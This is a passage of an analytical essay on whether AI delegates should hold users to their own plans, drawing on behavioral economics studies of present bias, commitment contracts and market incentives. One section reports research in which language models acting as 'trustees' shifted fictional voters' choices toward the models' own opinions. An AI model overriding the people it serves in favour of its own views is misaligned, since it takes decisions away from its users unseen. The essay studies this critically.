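In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues asked 289 American adults who had used AI before how they would divide tasks with an AI agent. The team wrote 45 scenarios in nine domains: household management, work, travel, physical health, mental health, learning, creative work, communication and personal finance. Each respondent rated one randomly chosen scenario from every domain. The survey ran between April and July 2026.

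Respondents rated how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They chose "the entire amount" in 15 percent of ratings and "none" in 16 percent. They were most willing to hand over travel and communication, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 32 percent of ratings were "none". They trusted a team of a human and an AI more than an AI agent alone (3.43 versus 3.02 on a five-point scale).

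Respondents who wanted at least some automation then described in their own words how the AI should do the task. In two thirds of these answers, they asked it to help, suggest or work alongside them. In almost half they asked it to carry out the task, and in a quarter they asked for both. One person wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work while a human stays involved, supervises or has the final say.

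The evidence that people want the final say is weaker than the label suggests. Only 8.8 percent of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or a right to override for the user. Other respondents may have taken this for granted, but the answers can't show how many did.

The reasons for wanting control also matter, because some may fade. Each additional point of trust in the agent went with people wanting to hand over more, by 0.47 points on the five-point automation scale, while each additional point of worry that automation would make life less fulfilling went with only 0.08 points less. If people hold back mainly because they expect mistakes, they may hand over more as agents improve. Sugden's argument gives a reason for keeping control even over an agent that never makes mistakes, but the survey offers only modest support for that motive.

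Keeping the final say doesn't settle the conflict between plan and impulse, since a user can have that say when making the plan on Sunday or when tempted to break it on Tuesday. The survey had no question about what an agent should do when two of its user's own instructions conflict, so people who favor bounded autonomy could want it to follow either one.

### When the assistant decides what is good for someone

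A delegate that can tell an emergency from an excuse would need no penalty for overriding the plan. It could check the calendar, see that the exam had moved and drop Sunday's plan by itself. But the user would then depend on its judgment, and *From Delegates to Trustees* gives a reason to be wary of that.

In that experiment, GPT-4o generated a hundred varied, fictional American voters. Four models, all now superseded, voted on policies for them, either as a "delegate" predicting each person's vote or as a "trustee" weighing the consequences. The trustee's formula could give more or less weight to the long term. Each model also gave its default view of every policy, without a voter to represent.

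On contested policies, giving weight to the long term moved votes toward the model's own view. The share of votes matching that view rose from 57 to 72 percent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 percent for GPT-4o. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. The change varied widely across voters. Agreement with the model's view rose from 19 to 62 percent among Republican profiles but fell from 92 to 86 percent among Democratic profiles. It rose from 54 to 76 percent among profiles with incomes under $50,000 and from 73 to 78 percent among those with incomes over $100,000.

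Trustee voting looked better on matters where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 to nearly 100 percent. But all four models shared the experts' view on these policies, so a pull toward the models' own opinions would have produced the same improvement. Because the voters were invented, nobody can check whether any of the votes would have served their interests.

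A delegate that quotes the user's own Sunday instruction avoids much of this problem, because the aim comes from the user. The problem returns when the delegate has to judge exceptions. It might accept a friend's birthday as a reason to skip studying but not a football match, and the user may never learn that the model made that distinction. An override leaves that judgment with the user, who will sometimes lapse.

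In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 percent of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users. Some said they wanted to make their own decisions. Others feared bias, which they variously described as Western, left-wing or right-wing. Both reasons would apply to an AI trustee, but they apply less clearly to an assistant that enforces a rule its user wrote.

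There is little direct evidence on how people react when an AI refuses or overrides them for their own good. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should train language models for users' long-run well-being, but warns that heavy-handed guidance can provoke reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom seems threatened. It also argues that simply deferring to users may not serve them well. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes designing AI to support human flourishing, but does not settle when an AI may resist a user's short-term preferences or who has the standing to define flourishing.

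Some users don't insist on making decisions themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large-scale analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found people who treated the assistant as an authority. Some asked it for complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on their own values, and appear to have followed them word for word. This suggests that people can want to stay in charge, just as they can want to study, and still take an easier option when one is available. It doesn't show that they would accept a refusal, since the assistant was giving them what they asked for.

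## The view that markets will favor indulgent assistants whatever users want

A market can fail to supply patient delegates even if most people sincerely want to keep to their plans. Companies earn money from what users pay for and use. The fully naive student in the running example expects to study on Tuesday with any assistant, and so pays nothing for a patient one. When the student gives up, the company behind an indulgent assistant can profit from the lapse, for instance through a commission on the food order.

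### How many customers a patient delegate needs

Suppose that money can measure satisfaction, and that a single company supplies all assistants and builds only one kind. Every user has a β of 0.7 and is either fully sophisticated or fully naive. An indulgent assistant earns 0.6 from each lapse, and everyone lapses, so it earns 0.6 per user each Tuesday. A patient delegate can charge up to 2.1, but only sophisticated users will pay. If they make up a share s of all users, the patient delegate earns more when

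2.1s > 0.6, which means that s must exceed about 29 percent.

The company makes more money by indulging everyone, including people who would gladly have paid for restraint, if the share of sophisticated users is below a certain threshold. That threshold is the revenue from a lapse divided by the price of preventing one.

| Situation | Revenue per lapse | Price of the patient delegate | Share of sophisticated users needed |
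|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.6 | 2.1 | 29% |
| Users feel the fee only when next month's bill arrives | 0.6 | 3 | 20% |
| Studying costs 12 instead of 10 on half of all Tuesdays | 0.6 | 1.4 | 43% |
| A second patient delegate forces the price down | 0.6 | 0.7 | 86% |
| The company earns nothing from lapses | 0 | 2.1 | Any |

Whether real users reach such a threshold depends on how many of them foresee their lapses, which experiments have tried to measure, and on how the company makes money. A company that takes commissions or sells advertising has a reason to prefer users who lapse, while one that earns its money from flat subscriptions does not.

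The company could also sell both patient and indulgent assistants. If 20 percent of users were sophisticated, it would earn an average of 0.9 per user by charging them 2.1 for the patient assistant and giving everyone else the indulgent one, compared with 0.6 from indulgence alone. A single supplier would therefore keep indulgence as the standard setting and offer patience as a paid extra, as long as the extra brought in more than it cost to build. Naive users alone can't explain why patient assistants would disappear from the market, so the pessimistic view relies on competition between companies to explain it.

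### Why rivals can undo a commitment

In *On the feasibility of market solutions to self-control problems*, Kőszegi (2005) examines markets for harmful goods, which are pleasant now but do harm later, and beneficial goods, which are the reverse. Present-biased people buy more harmful goods and fewer beneficial goods than they would have chosen in advance. A surcharge on the harmful good can exactly correct the overbuying if it equals (1 − β) times the later harm, which is the part that present bias leads people to ignore. For the student, this surcharge is 3.9, the same as the override cost that would stop every lapse.

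Such surcharges can be large. Kőszegi values the years of life lost to smoking at about $30 per pack of cigarettes, which would justify a surcharge of roughly $3 a pack for smokers with a β of 0.9 and $12 for those with a β of 0.6.

Companies might set prices like these without a government requiring it. Kőszegi starts from a 2004 model by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, in which companies sell contracts with a fixed fee and a price per use. They charge more than cost for each use of a harmful good and less than cost for each use of a beneficial one, such as a gym visit. Sophisticated customers want these prices because the prices restrain them. Naive customers accept the same prices because they misjudge how much they will consume. They expect to go to the gym often, so an expensive membership with free visits looks like a bargain, and once they have paid, the free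 visits do encourage them to go. If customers can't buy elsewhere, Kőszegi finds no general tendency for the market to supply too little restraint.

Gyms do sell memberships of this kind, but this is weak evidence for the model. Johannesson (2005) points out in *Comment on Botond Köszegi* that an extra visit costs a gym very little, so a flat fee would make sense even if its customers had perfect self-control.

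The result changes when customers can buy elsewhere at the moment of temptation. A contract that makes gym visits cheap still works, since nobody who has prepaid for visits would pay a competitor. But making hamburgers expensive doesn't work, because other restaurants will sell them at the ordinary price. For harmful goods, Kőszegi concludes that if customers can switch sellers freely, the outcome is the same as if nobody could make a contract in advance.

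A patient delegate that refuses the student's food order has the same weakness as the expensive hamburger. If opening another assistant takes effort worth less than 0.9, the margin by which the impulse wins on Tuesday, the student will open it and order the food anyway. A sophisticated student foresees this on Sunday and would turn down the patient delegate even if it were free, because it would only add the effort of switching. Its price then falls from 2.1 to zero, and selling it is unprofitable however many users are sophisticated.

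Rivals can also make switching more attractive by offering discounts. An assistant that earns 0.6 from a lapse can give the user an instant discount of up to 0.6 without losing money, so the effort of switching would have to exceed 1.5 to keep the student on the plan. On tired evenings, when the effort of studying is 12, it would have to exceed 3.5. Moving a calendar, passwords and payment details to a new assistant might take that much effort, but ordering one dinner from an app already on the phone would not.

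Rewarding the planned action should work better than obstructing the impulse. Suppose the student leaves a deposit of 2 with the delegate on Sunday and gets it back immediately after studying. On Tuesday, studying is then worth 9.1 + 2 = 11.1, more than the 10 from an evening off, even if a rival adds a discount of 0.6. But the delegate would have to check that the student studied. Kőszegi raises the same problem for exercise subsidies, because some people would go to the gym for $10 and watch television there.

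Competition may be harmful in markets for temptations. Johannesson notes that a monopoly might serve smokers better because it would charge more for cigarettes, though a tax could raise the price more precisely. With a single supplier, the student would at least have no other assistant to turn to.

### Selling restraint and the way out of it

Even customers who can't switch may end up without restraint if the contract lets them pay to remove it. Kőszegi shows that any naivety, however slight, is enough for this to happen when companies can design such contracts freely.

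Suppose a student is almost sophisticated, with a β of 0.7 and a β̂ of 0.72. The student expects to value the benefit of studying at 9.36 on Tuesday, correctly predicts a lapse and is willing to pay up to 2.1 for a patient delegate. The company adds a clause that lets the student cancel the plan on the day for a fee of 0.8. On Sunday, the student expects an evening off to be worth only 0.64 more than studying, so the fee looks high enough to prevent a lapse. On Tuesday, the evening off is worth 0.9 more, so the student pays the fee and skips studying.

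The company has now charged the student for both the plan and a way out of it, and can still collect a commission on dinner. A competitor whose delegate holds users to their plans earns neither the exit fee nor the commission. It would lose this student to the first company, because that company can charge a lower subscription for a service that looks the same on Sunday.

Users need a way out of the contract for emergencies, so they can't protect themselves by refusing every contract that has one. An immediate override penalty of 1 would prevent the ordinary lapse and a penalty of 0.8 would not, but few people could tell on Sunday which would be enough.

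The company has to know the user well. A fee of 0.8 works this way only if β is below about 0.71 and β̂ is above that, and Kőszegi acknowledges that companies usually can't observe β. An assistant that has handled someone's evenings for months might estimate it. More naive users are also easier to target. If β̂ were 0.75, any fee between 0.25 and 0.9 would work.

Kőszegi later developed the argument for borrowing with Paul Heidhues, in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (2010). In their model of a competitive market, lenders offer cheap credit to people who repay quickly and charge large penalties for small delays. Borrowers who underestimate their present bias expect to repay on time, so they borrow too much, fall behind and pay the penalties. Competition doesn't protect them, because lenders compete on the cheap terms that borrowers expect to use. Heidhues and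 Kőszegi find that banning large penalties for small delays can make borrowers better off. They also cite research on payday loans, which found that most borrowers eventually defaulted, but only after paying heavily to keep the loan going. The calibrations in that research could explain this behavior only if borrowers were partially naive.

Penalties don't prove that customers are naive, however. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, derive similar contracts for borrowers whose patience varies randomly between periods and who know this. These borrowers have no conflict between an earlier and a later self. They plan to spend early if they turn out to be impatient, and accept worse terms in that case. If their beliefs are correct, a regulator who knows no more than the lenders can't improve on what the market gives them. Likewise, a fee for canceling Sunday's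 plan could be a fair price for flexibility to some users even if it traps others.

### Temptation in small portions

Companies also decide how often a user has to choose. *Just One More Clip* (Bao, 2026) argues that short videos worsen overuse because the temptation to watch outlasts each video and starts again with the next.

In the model behind this argument, each minute of watching has a true value x, which is negative if the viewer has something better to do. Temptation adds κ to each of the next χ minutes and nothing to later ones. When videos last n minutes, the viewer starts another if

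nx + min(n, χ)κ > 0.

Suppose that x is −1, κ is 2 and temptation lasts for 10 minutes. A one-minute clip seems worth −1 + 2 = 1, so the viewer watches it, faces the same choice a minute later and keeps going. A 40-minute episode seems worth −40 + 20 = −20, so the same viewer never starts it. The viewer would start any video shorter than 20 minutes.

Bao tested the idea with data from an American platform for short dramas. Across 353 series, each additional minute of episode length was associated with a completion rate 2.4 percentage points lower, compared with an average rate of 11.4 percent. Most of the analysis covers 11,512 users of the platform's most popular series, which has 80 one-minute episodes. After some free episodes, viewers pay with tokens, which they can buy in packs. A $4.99 pack unlocks about eight episodes at 62 cents each, and a $29.99 pack unlocks the whole series at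 37 cents each. Someone who plans to watch the whole series should buy the large pack, so Bao uses pack size to estimate how much each viewer intended to watch. By this measure, paying users watched 82.1 percent more than they intended, according to the abstract that the economics blog Marginal Revolution posted in September 2026.

Buying a small pack can also be a sensible way to try out a series. To allow for this, Bao calculated what viewers would have saved by replacing their first $4.99 pack at each stage with a $9.99 one. Before episode 40, the larger pack would have cost them more on average, as expected if they were sampling. Between episodes 40 and 70, it would have saved them money, but only 20 or 30 cents at first and $2.62 toward the end, and each average is based on fewer than 100 purchases. The evidence for overuse is therefore less certain than the 82.1 percent figure suggests.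 Bao's estimate of how long temptation lasts also changed, from 6.6 minutes in the 2025 draft to 11.2 in the later abstract.

Bao then used an estimated model to simulate changes to the platform. User surplus is what viewing is worth to a user, not counting temptation, minus what they pay.

| Design | Average user surplus | Profit per user |
|---|---|---|
| Current platform | −$0.25 | $5.32 |
| No $4.99 pack | $0.21 | $4.01 |
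| Default time limit that costs $0.50 to override | $0.06 | $3.87 |
| Five-minute break after each purchase | −$0.07 | $4.61 |

Every change helps users and reduces profit, so the platform has no financial reason to adopt any of them. The time limit is the closest to a patient delegate with an override. In the simulation, 77 percent of users kept to the limit when overriding it cost only 10 cents, and 99 percent did when it cost 50 cents. These results assume that all users are naive, so we can't infer from them how many would choose a limit for themselves.

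An AI delegate could ask its user at six o'clock how many episodes to play that evening, instead of asking after every episode whether to play another. The user would then make a single large choice rather than a series of small ones, and the delegate may not have to refuse anything. But a company that earns money from each episode would earn less if its delegate asked only once. The company might not even notice the harm to users, since a platform can mistake time spent for satisfaction, as in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model.

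### Long contracts

The most direct theoretical challenge to this pessimism is Gottlieb and Zhang's *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (2021). They observe that earlier models usually have only three periods, although a period is supposed to last about a day. They find that with many more periods, a competitive market can give naive people almost exactly what their long-run preferences call for.

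Exploitation is easy in a short contract. Suppose a fully naive person with a β of 0.5 has a total income of 1 to spend over three periods. A company gives them about 0.30 immediately and a choice between two options for later. The patient option pays nothing in the second period and 1.85 in the third, while the impatient option pays 0.30 and then 0.09. The person signs because they expect to choose the patient option, which promises nearly twice their total income. But in the second period they choose the impatient option, and the company keeps 0.32.

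Competition forces companies to pass such profits back to their customers. If the contract runs for many periods, the customer keeps expecting to cut spending in the next period and then putting it off again. Spending therefore stays smooth until the final period, when the customer has to make the whole cut. As the contract gets longer, that one bad period matters less, and the loss from present bias shrinks toward zero.

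Gottlieb and Zhang also examined which conditions this result needs.

| Change to the model | Does the loss still vanish in long contracts? |
|---|---|
| Companies don't know how naive the user is | Yes |
| Users can leave the contract at any time | Yes, apart from limits that the freedom to leave creates |
| Companies have the bargaining power | Yes, but users end up worse off than without a contract |
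| Companies don't know the user's β | No |
| Users can sign with several companies at once | No |
| The contract is about effort instead of spending | No |

The student's case fails the last two conditions, because a student who can open a second assistant has no exclusive contract, and studying is effort. In the version with effort, the user is supposed to do all the work very soon but keeps moving some of it to the next period, which is ordinary procrastination. A delegate that manages someone's savings fits the theory better, if the person can't borrow against the money elsewhere. The delegate would also have to know the person's β, the same knowledge that lets a company set a profitable escape fee.

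Two later results narrow the theory. Chatterjee and Garrett report that Citanna and Siconolfi (2022) found that losses need not vanish when people are unsure how much self-control they will have. Chatterjee and Garrett's own model measures welfare by the preferences people turn out to have, with no separate long-run self. By that standard, companies cater too much to the patient person a naive user expects to become, and long contracts make people wait too long for their money. Sugden might find this standard the more natural way to judge a delegate, since he gives Sunday's self no special authority.

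### Competition among AI providers

Newer models deal with AI companies directly. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a user can do well when every available AI serves its provider's interests. In their example, a doctor consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a drug company and biased toward its own product. No single AI is aligned with the doctor, but the biases cancel out on average. When some weighted average of the providers' aims is close to the user's, competition can leave the user about as well off as a perfectly aligned AI would.

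Collina and colleagues prove this for several kinds of user. In the version with the fewest assumptions about information, the user tests every AI and then uses only the one that would serve them best, so providers have to be helpful to win that user. They also tested the averaging condition on ethical judgments, film ratings and opinion polls, and found that a mixture of models matched people's views better than any single model did.

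A second paper by Collina and colleagues, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), extends the result to many users with different aims. If providers can tailor an AI to each person, competition serves every user well under a similar condition. If they must offer everyone the same AI, providers may withhold useful information from all users to avoid helping some of them act in ways the providers dislike.

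Users with present bias don't fit these models easily, because the models give each person one fixed set of preferences. The student has one ranking on Sunday and another on Tuesday, and providers will compete to satisfy whichever one determines the choice of assistant. If the student can choose again every evening, the assistant that is most obliging on Tuesday will win. One version of the model in the first paper allows for users who make random errors, but present bias pushes every error in the same direction.

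The averaging condition is also harder to meet. The drug companies' biases cancel because each company favors a different drug. If every assistant earns a commission when its user lapses, all the biases are toward lapses, and averaging them can't remove the distortion. But a single provider with the opposite interest could be enough. If one assistant gains 0.6 from a lapse and another, perhaps run by a university, loses 0.6, their aims average out to the student's own.

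The student would still have to judge the assistants correctly. A naive student who compared a patient assistant with an indulgent one on a Sunday would rate them equally, expecting to study with either. After using each for a few months, the student could count how many Tuesdays they had spent studying. That comparison is much closer to the evaluation that Collina and colleagues assume.

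## Whether people accept restraint when it is offered

Economists have offered gym members, savers, borrowers, gamers and students limits on their own behavior. If people want patient delegates, we would expect many to accept such offers, at least when accepting takes little money or effort. If they would rather keep the decision for themselves, we would expect them to prefer limits they can override. If they don't foresee their lapses, most will decline, including many who would benefit.

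Take-up, the share of people who accept an offer, varies too much to decide between these views. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a list of 14 studies of contracts with penalties, in which take-up ranged from 11 to 73 percent and averaged 22 percent. Take-up can be much higher when the limit is free. *Digital addiction* (The Hamilton Project, 2026) describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people were offered a tool to limit their own phone use, and 89 percent used it. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reports an experiment on privacy choices in which 10 percent of participants paid to commit in advance and 14.4 percent paid to stay flexible.

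High take-up supports the first view only if people accept restraint because they want help with self-control. An experiment at an American gym tested whether that is why they accept it.

### Contracts to exercise more, and to exercise less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, recruited 1,248 members of a gym in a large Midwestern city. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so someone without self-control problems has no reason to take it, yet 49 percent of members did. The share was 64 percent when the target was 8 visits and 32 percent when it was 16.

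The researchers gave the 12-visit contract to some members at random, regardless of what they had chosen. Members with no incentive went about 7 times. The contract added 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and 4.0 among those who had not.

These results are weaker evidence than they first appear that people know their weaknesses and want help, because some of the same members also accepted the opposite contract. Carrera and colleagues offered them contracts that paid the $80 only if they went no more than a set number of times, such as 11. Depending on the threshold, between 27 and 34 percent accepted. Nearly half of those who took a contract to go more also took the one to go less at the same threshold, and people who accepted either were more likely to accept the other. Wanting self-control can explain one of these choices but not both.

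Carrera and colleagues attribute this to mistakes people make when they value unfamiliar contracts, which inflate take-up of anything few people want. Suppose that 5 percent of people want a contract and that everyone picks the wrong option 10 percent of the time. Then 4.5 percent choose the contract because they want it and 9.5 percent choose it by mistake, so take-up is 14 percent, nearly three times the real demand. Some people may also like saying yes, or assume that researchers wouldn't offer something worthless. Anyone prone to these errors will tend to accept both contracts.

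Members don't seem to have chosen the contracts to go less because they misread them. Those who expected to go more often gave themselves a higher chance of meeting targets to go more and a lower chance of meeting targets to go less. Excluding the few who failed attention or comprehension checks lowered take-up of the contracts to go less only from 31 to 30 percent.

The researchers measured demand for self-control separately. They asked members how often they would go if they earned a reward for each visit, and how much they would pay for that reward. Someone who expects to go 12 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $12. Anything they would pay above that is the value they place on getting their later self to go. By a cautious version of this measure, members valued each additional visit at $1.78 on average, so they did want to exercise more than they expected to. But members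 one standard deviation higher on the measure were only about 3 percentage points more likely to accept the contracts, and those who most overestimated their future attendance were more likely to accept than those who judged it well.

Carrera and colleagues showed a random half of the members a graph of their past visits. In later rounds, they also told these members that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. The graph and this information together made forecasts more realistic and increased what members would pay to change their own behavior, but reduced take-up of the contracts to go more. Members could now see that they might miss the target and lose the $80, as 35 percent of those who took a contract did. The researchers estimate that people who accepted the contracts lost between $8 and $19 each on average, judged by their own long-run preferences.

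This complicates the idea that a delegate could make the student want its help more by showing them how many Tuesdays they had skipped. Seeing that record might make the student keener on help that makes studying more rewarding, but warier of a contract that charges them for failing.

The demand may not all have been noise, since just over half of the members who took a contract to go more refused the one to go less. But even their choices did not track the separate measure of self-control. A company that counts sign-ups for a patient delegate could run the same check by also offering a delegate that holds users to doing less of what they planned. If many people accept both, the sign-ups overstate the demand for patience.

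### Paying to avoid temptation

Noise can't easily explain the choices in a laboratory experiment reported in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices* (Toussaert, 2018). Participants earned money by doing a tedious attention task, and could give up further earnings to read a sensational personal story from someone else in the room. Beforehand, they ranked three situations: doing the task with no story available, having the choice to read the story, and getting the story for certain.

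Between 23 and 36 percent of participants, depending on how strictly they are classified, ranked having no story first, having the choice to read it second, and getting it for certain last. They wanted the temptation removed even though they expected to resist it. A random draw left some of them with the choice anyway, and only one of those read the story, compared with over 20 percent of the other participants. Random mistakes would not produce rankings that match people's predictions and later behavior so closely.

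Only 2.5 percent of participants fitted the standard present-bias model, in which people restrict their own choices because they expect to give in to temptation. The larger group fits Fudenberg and Levine's assumption that resisting temptation is unpleasant in itself. A delegate would help such people more by hiding food offers than by refusing orders they would not have placed anyway.

*Pessimism and Overcommitment* (Ek and Samahita, 2022) examined whether people pay the right amount to avoid temptation. In the study, 409 Americans copied rows of blurry Greek letters for 15 minutes, at 50 cents per correct row, while YouTube videos appeared around the work. Participants could bid up to $1 to remove the videos. Forty percent did, bidding 27 cents on average. A random draw left nearly everyone with the videos anyway, so the researchers could compare each person's bid with how much less they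 earned than in an earlier round without videos.

People also improved with practice between the two rounds, which hid some of the harm from the videos. The results depend heavily on whether one corrects for the improvement.

| | Bid too much | Bid too little | Total loss from bidding too much | Total loss from bidding too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for practice | 29% | 16% | $13.30 | $11.31 |
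| Corrected for practice | 19% | 48% | $6.42 | $30.75 |

The correction is reasonable, but it is based on the improvement of just 26 people whose videos disappeared. The published version, *Too much commitment?* (2023), argues that pure noise could not explain why people underpaid more than they overpaid. But Ek and Samahita's 2019 paper, also called *Pessimism and Overcommitment*, found the reverse among 289 students in a Czech laboratory, where internet access was the temptation. Of these students, 23 percent bid more than the temptation cost them in lost earnings, and fewer than 5 percent bid less. Some who seemed to overpay may also have been paying to avoid having to resist, which lost earnings don't measure.

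### Limits that people can take or leave

Outside the laboratory, Acland and Chow (2018, *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*) let players of an online game limit their own play. About 25 percent did so, and half of those used the limits at least about 60 percent of the time. Players who used the limits had previously played longer and more often than those who did not, which suggests that the players with more reason to want limits were more likely to use them.

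The offer shortened sessions by 2.8 percent and made them 6.1 percent less frequent, but players stayed with the game for 5.5 percent more weeks. If these effects multiply, total playing time fell by only about 4 percent. A company that sells subscriptions could gain from such limits, while one that earns money from every minute of play might lose a little.

The app Pocket Points attracted more people but seems to have been less well targeted. It gives university students points for leaving their phones locked in class, which they can exchange for discounts, and they can stop at any time by unlocking the phone. Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2023), in *From Distraction to Dedication*, recruited 1,000 undergraduates at Texas A&M University and asked 497, chosen at random, to install it. Of these, 265 used it at least once. Impatient students were less likely to use it, and students who said their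 phones distracted them were no more likely than others to do so.

Students asked to install the app later reported slightly less distraction in class, by 0.13 standard deviations. Their grades were 0.05 to 0.07 points higher on a four-point scale, a difference too small to distinguish clearly from chance, though it was clearer excluding failed and unfinished courses. They also spent less time studying on campus, so some of the attention they gained in class may have replaced work elsewhere. Because the app rewards students with discounts, we can't tell how many wanted restraint and how many wanted the discounts.

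### Signing the wrong contract, or refusing the right one

Accepting restraint can leave people worse off. For *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and 913 people in low-income areas. Everyone received a savings plan for an upcoming expense and a free ordinary account. John offered a random half of them an account that required regular installments and charged a penalty for missing them. Customers chose the size of the penalty, which went to charity.

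Twenty-seven percent of those offered the contract signed up. Bank savings rose by an average of 429 pesos, about $10, among everyone who received the offer, including those who declined, compared with 27 pesos among people without such an offer. But 55 percent of those who signed broke the contract and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, roughly a day's wage. More than half of these failures happened right after people opened the account, which is hard to attribute to bad luck.

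For a given degree of present bias, people with more foresight were less likely to sign the contract. Those who did sign chose larger penalties and broke the contract less often. John's explanation is that many customers chose penalties too small to make them keep the contract. The almost sophisticated student who accepted an exit fee of 0.8 made the same mistake. A fully sophisticated student would have refused that contract, so a refusal can be a sign of foresight.

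DiTraglia and colleagues found the opposite problem among about 4,500 pawnshop customers in Mexico City. The standard loan lets borrowers repay whenever they like within three months, but those who don't finish lose their valuables, usually gold, and any payments they have made. The researchers introduced an alternative with monthly installments and a 2 percent fee on late ones. They gave some borrowers the standard loan, some the installment loan, and others a choice.

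Only 11 percent of borrowers with a choice took installments, but requiring installments reduced borrowers' average financial costs by 19 percent and made default 17.5 percent less likely. Comparing borrowers who had to pay in installments with those who could choose also made it possible to estimate the effect on people who would have refused. Those people saved at least as much as the average borrower. The gym members who got contracts they had turned down also responded well.

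Borrowers put their chance of recovering their valuables at 92 percent on average, but 44 percent of standard loans ended in default. This overconfidence may explain why few borrowers chose installments, though neither the researchers' measure of overconfidence nor their measure of present bias predicted who did. The lender has little reason to correct borrowers' choices, since the researchers estimate that installments reduce its profit per borrower by 12 to 19 percent.

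### Why foresight may not be enough

People may also refuse restraint because it isn't worth much to them. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, observes that markets offer very few commitment devices beyond those that behavioral economists or their students helped create. He studies a person with a β of 0.7 who must spend an hour on a task, such as enrolling in a retirement plan, and loses $5 for every day of delay. The hour costs $20 on average, but anywhere from $0 to $40 on a given day, depending on what else the person has to do. They can commit in advance to doing the task on the first day or leave the timing open.

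Let V be the expected total cost of leaving it open, including both effort and delay. On any day, doing the task costs c now, while waiting costs $5 plus V later. The person therefore acts when

c < β(5 + V).

For a sophisticated person, this cutoff is about $14.70 and the total cost, V, is about $16. Committing costs $20, because the person must then do the task on the first day, however busy that day is. The person therefore does better by leaving the timing open, despite procrastinating. Somebody without present bias would use a cutoff of $20 and face a total cost of $15, so present bias costs this person only about $1.

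Commitment is more attractive when a person's days vary less. The second row of the table shows Laibson's model applied to a task whose cost varies only between $15 and $25.

| Daily cost of the task | Cost of committing to the first day | Expected cost without commitment, β̂ = 0.7 | Expected cost without commitment, β̂ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $40 | $20 | $16.00 | $15.20 |
| $15 to $25 | $20 | $23.10 | $20.70 |

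In the second case, commitment is worth $3.10 to a sophisticated person but only 70 cents to a partially naive one with a β̂ of 0.85. Laibson estimates that setting up a commitment contract might cost about $5 in fees and trouble, so neither would buy one. He concludes that demand for commitment is a special case, though free or nearly free devices may still attract people. In the gym study, Carrera and colleagues similarly show that even moderate uncertainty should eliminate demand for such contracts among people who don't make mistakes.

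The model doesn't cover repeated temptations, such as when an evening student faces the same choice every week and small losses can add up. It also leaves out the discomfort of resisting, which seems to have mattered to Toussaert's participants.

### Personal rules for using AI

People have also tried to restrain their own use of AI. Padiyath, Shen and Ericson (2026), in *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI*, asked 217 students in a university Python course to write contracts for their own use of AI. Students set learning goals in the second week and wrote rules to match, such as working on a problem for at least 30 minutes before asking for help. They reviewed their rules after each of two midterm exams. The course allowed AI, and nobody enforced the contracts. But completing the reflections counted for 1.5 percent of the grade, so high participation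 is weak evidence of how many students would have chosen such a contract.

Of the 185 students who completed the final reflection, 58 percent said the contract had changed how they thought about using AI. Most of the benefit went to students who had arrived without settled habits. A quarter already had an approach, and for some of them it was to use AI heavily. One student cared more about getting the points than about understanding the material, so a delegate that withheld answers from this student would have been enforcing someone else's plan.

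Thirteen percent of students said they had forgotten about the contract between reviews. They had to open it only three times in the semester, and it was in a separate document from where they decided whether to ask for an answer. Another 11 percent valued their rules but abandoned them under pressure, for instance when they had started an assignment too late. Padiyath and colleagues point out that using AI freely required no self-control, while following the rules required it in hundreds of decisions. These figures come from students' own accounts in graded coursework, so they may understate how many broke their rules.

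Some students suggested stronger restraint. One wanted a limit on AI use like the screen-time limits on phones, and another wanted a tool that asked questions before giving correct code. Padiyath and colleagues plan to test whether making students' goals visible to AI tools would make those goals easier to stick to. A tool with access to the goals would be much closer to a patient delegate than a contract kept in a document that students forget about.

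### What an AI delegate changes

None of these experiments offered people an AI delegate, which could avoid several of the problems that made restraint unattractive. A user might set one up with a single sentence, which would be far less of a burden than the $5 of fees and trouble in Laibson's example. The students in the Python course had to remember their rules at the moment of temptation, but a delegate could apply the rule for the user.

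More importantly, a delegate can sometimes do the task itself. If it completes the retirement form, the user avoids nearly all of the task's $16 cost and only has to give instructions and check the result. Naive users would want this as much as sophisticated ones, because it saves them work whether or not they expect to procrastinate. Strong demand for such a delegate would therefore be poor evidence that people want restraint.

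For tasks that people have to do themselves, a delegate's main advantage would be telling exceptions from lapses. Laibson's contracts can't allow for busy days because only the person knows how busy they are. A delegate with access to the user's calendar and messages might know enough to insist on the task whenever it costs less than $20 and let it wait otherwise. In the first case in the table, this would reduce the expected cost from $16 to $15, whereas a rigid commitment would raise it to $20. Accepting the delegate's restraint would save the user only $1, so a few wrong guesses or a small fee could cancel the benefit.

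Users might also accept a patient delegate even if they don't expect to stray from their plans. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes people who choose organizations by how well previous members have fared, without working out why. A student who is sure they will study on Tuesday could likewise choose a delegate because other students who used it passed their exams.

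## Whether users foresee their own lapses

Whether people will pay for a patient delegate depends on β̂, the present bias they expect of themselves. Economists have measured how well people foresee their lapses in tedious work, phone use and borrowing, and the estimates range from hardly any foresight to almost perfect foresight.

### How to measure what people expect of themselves

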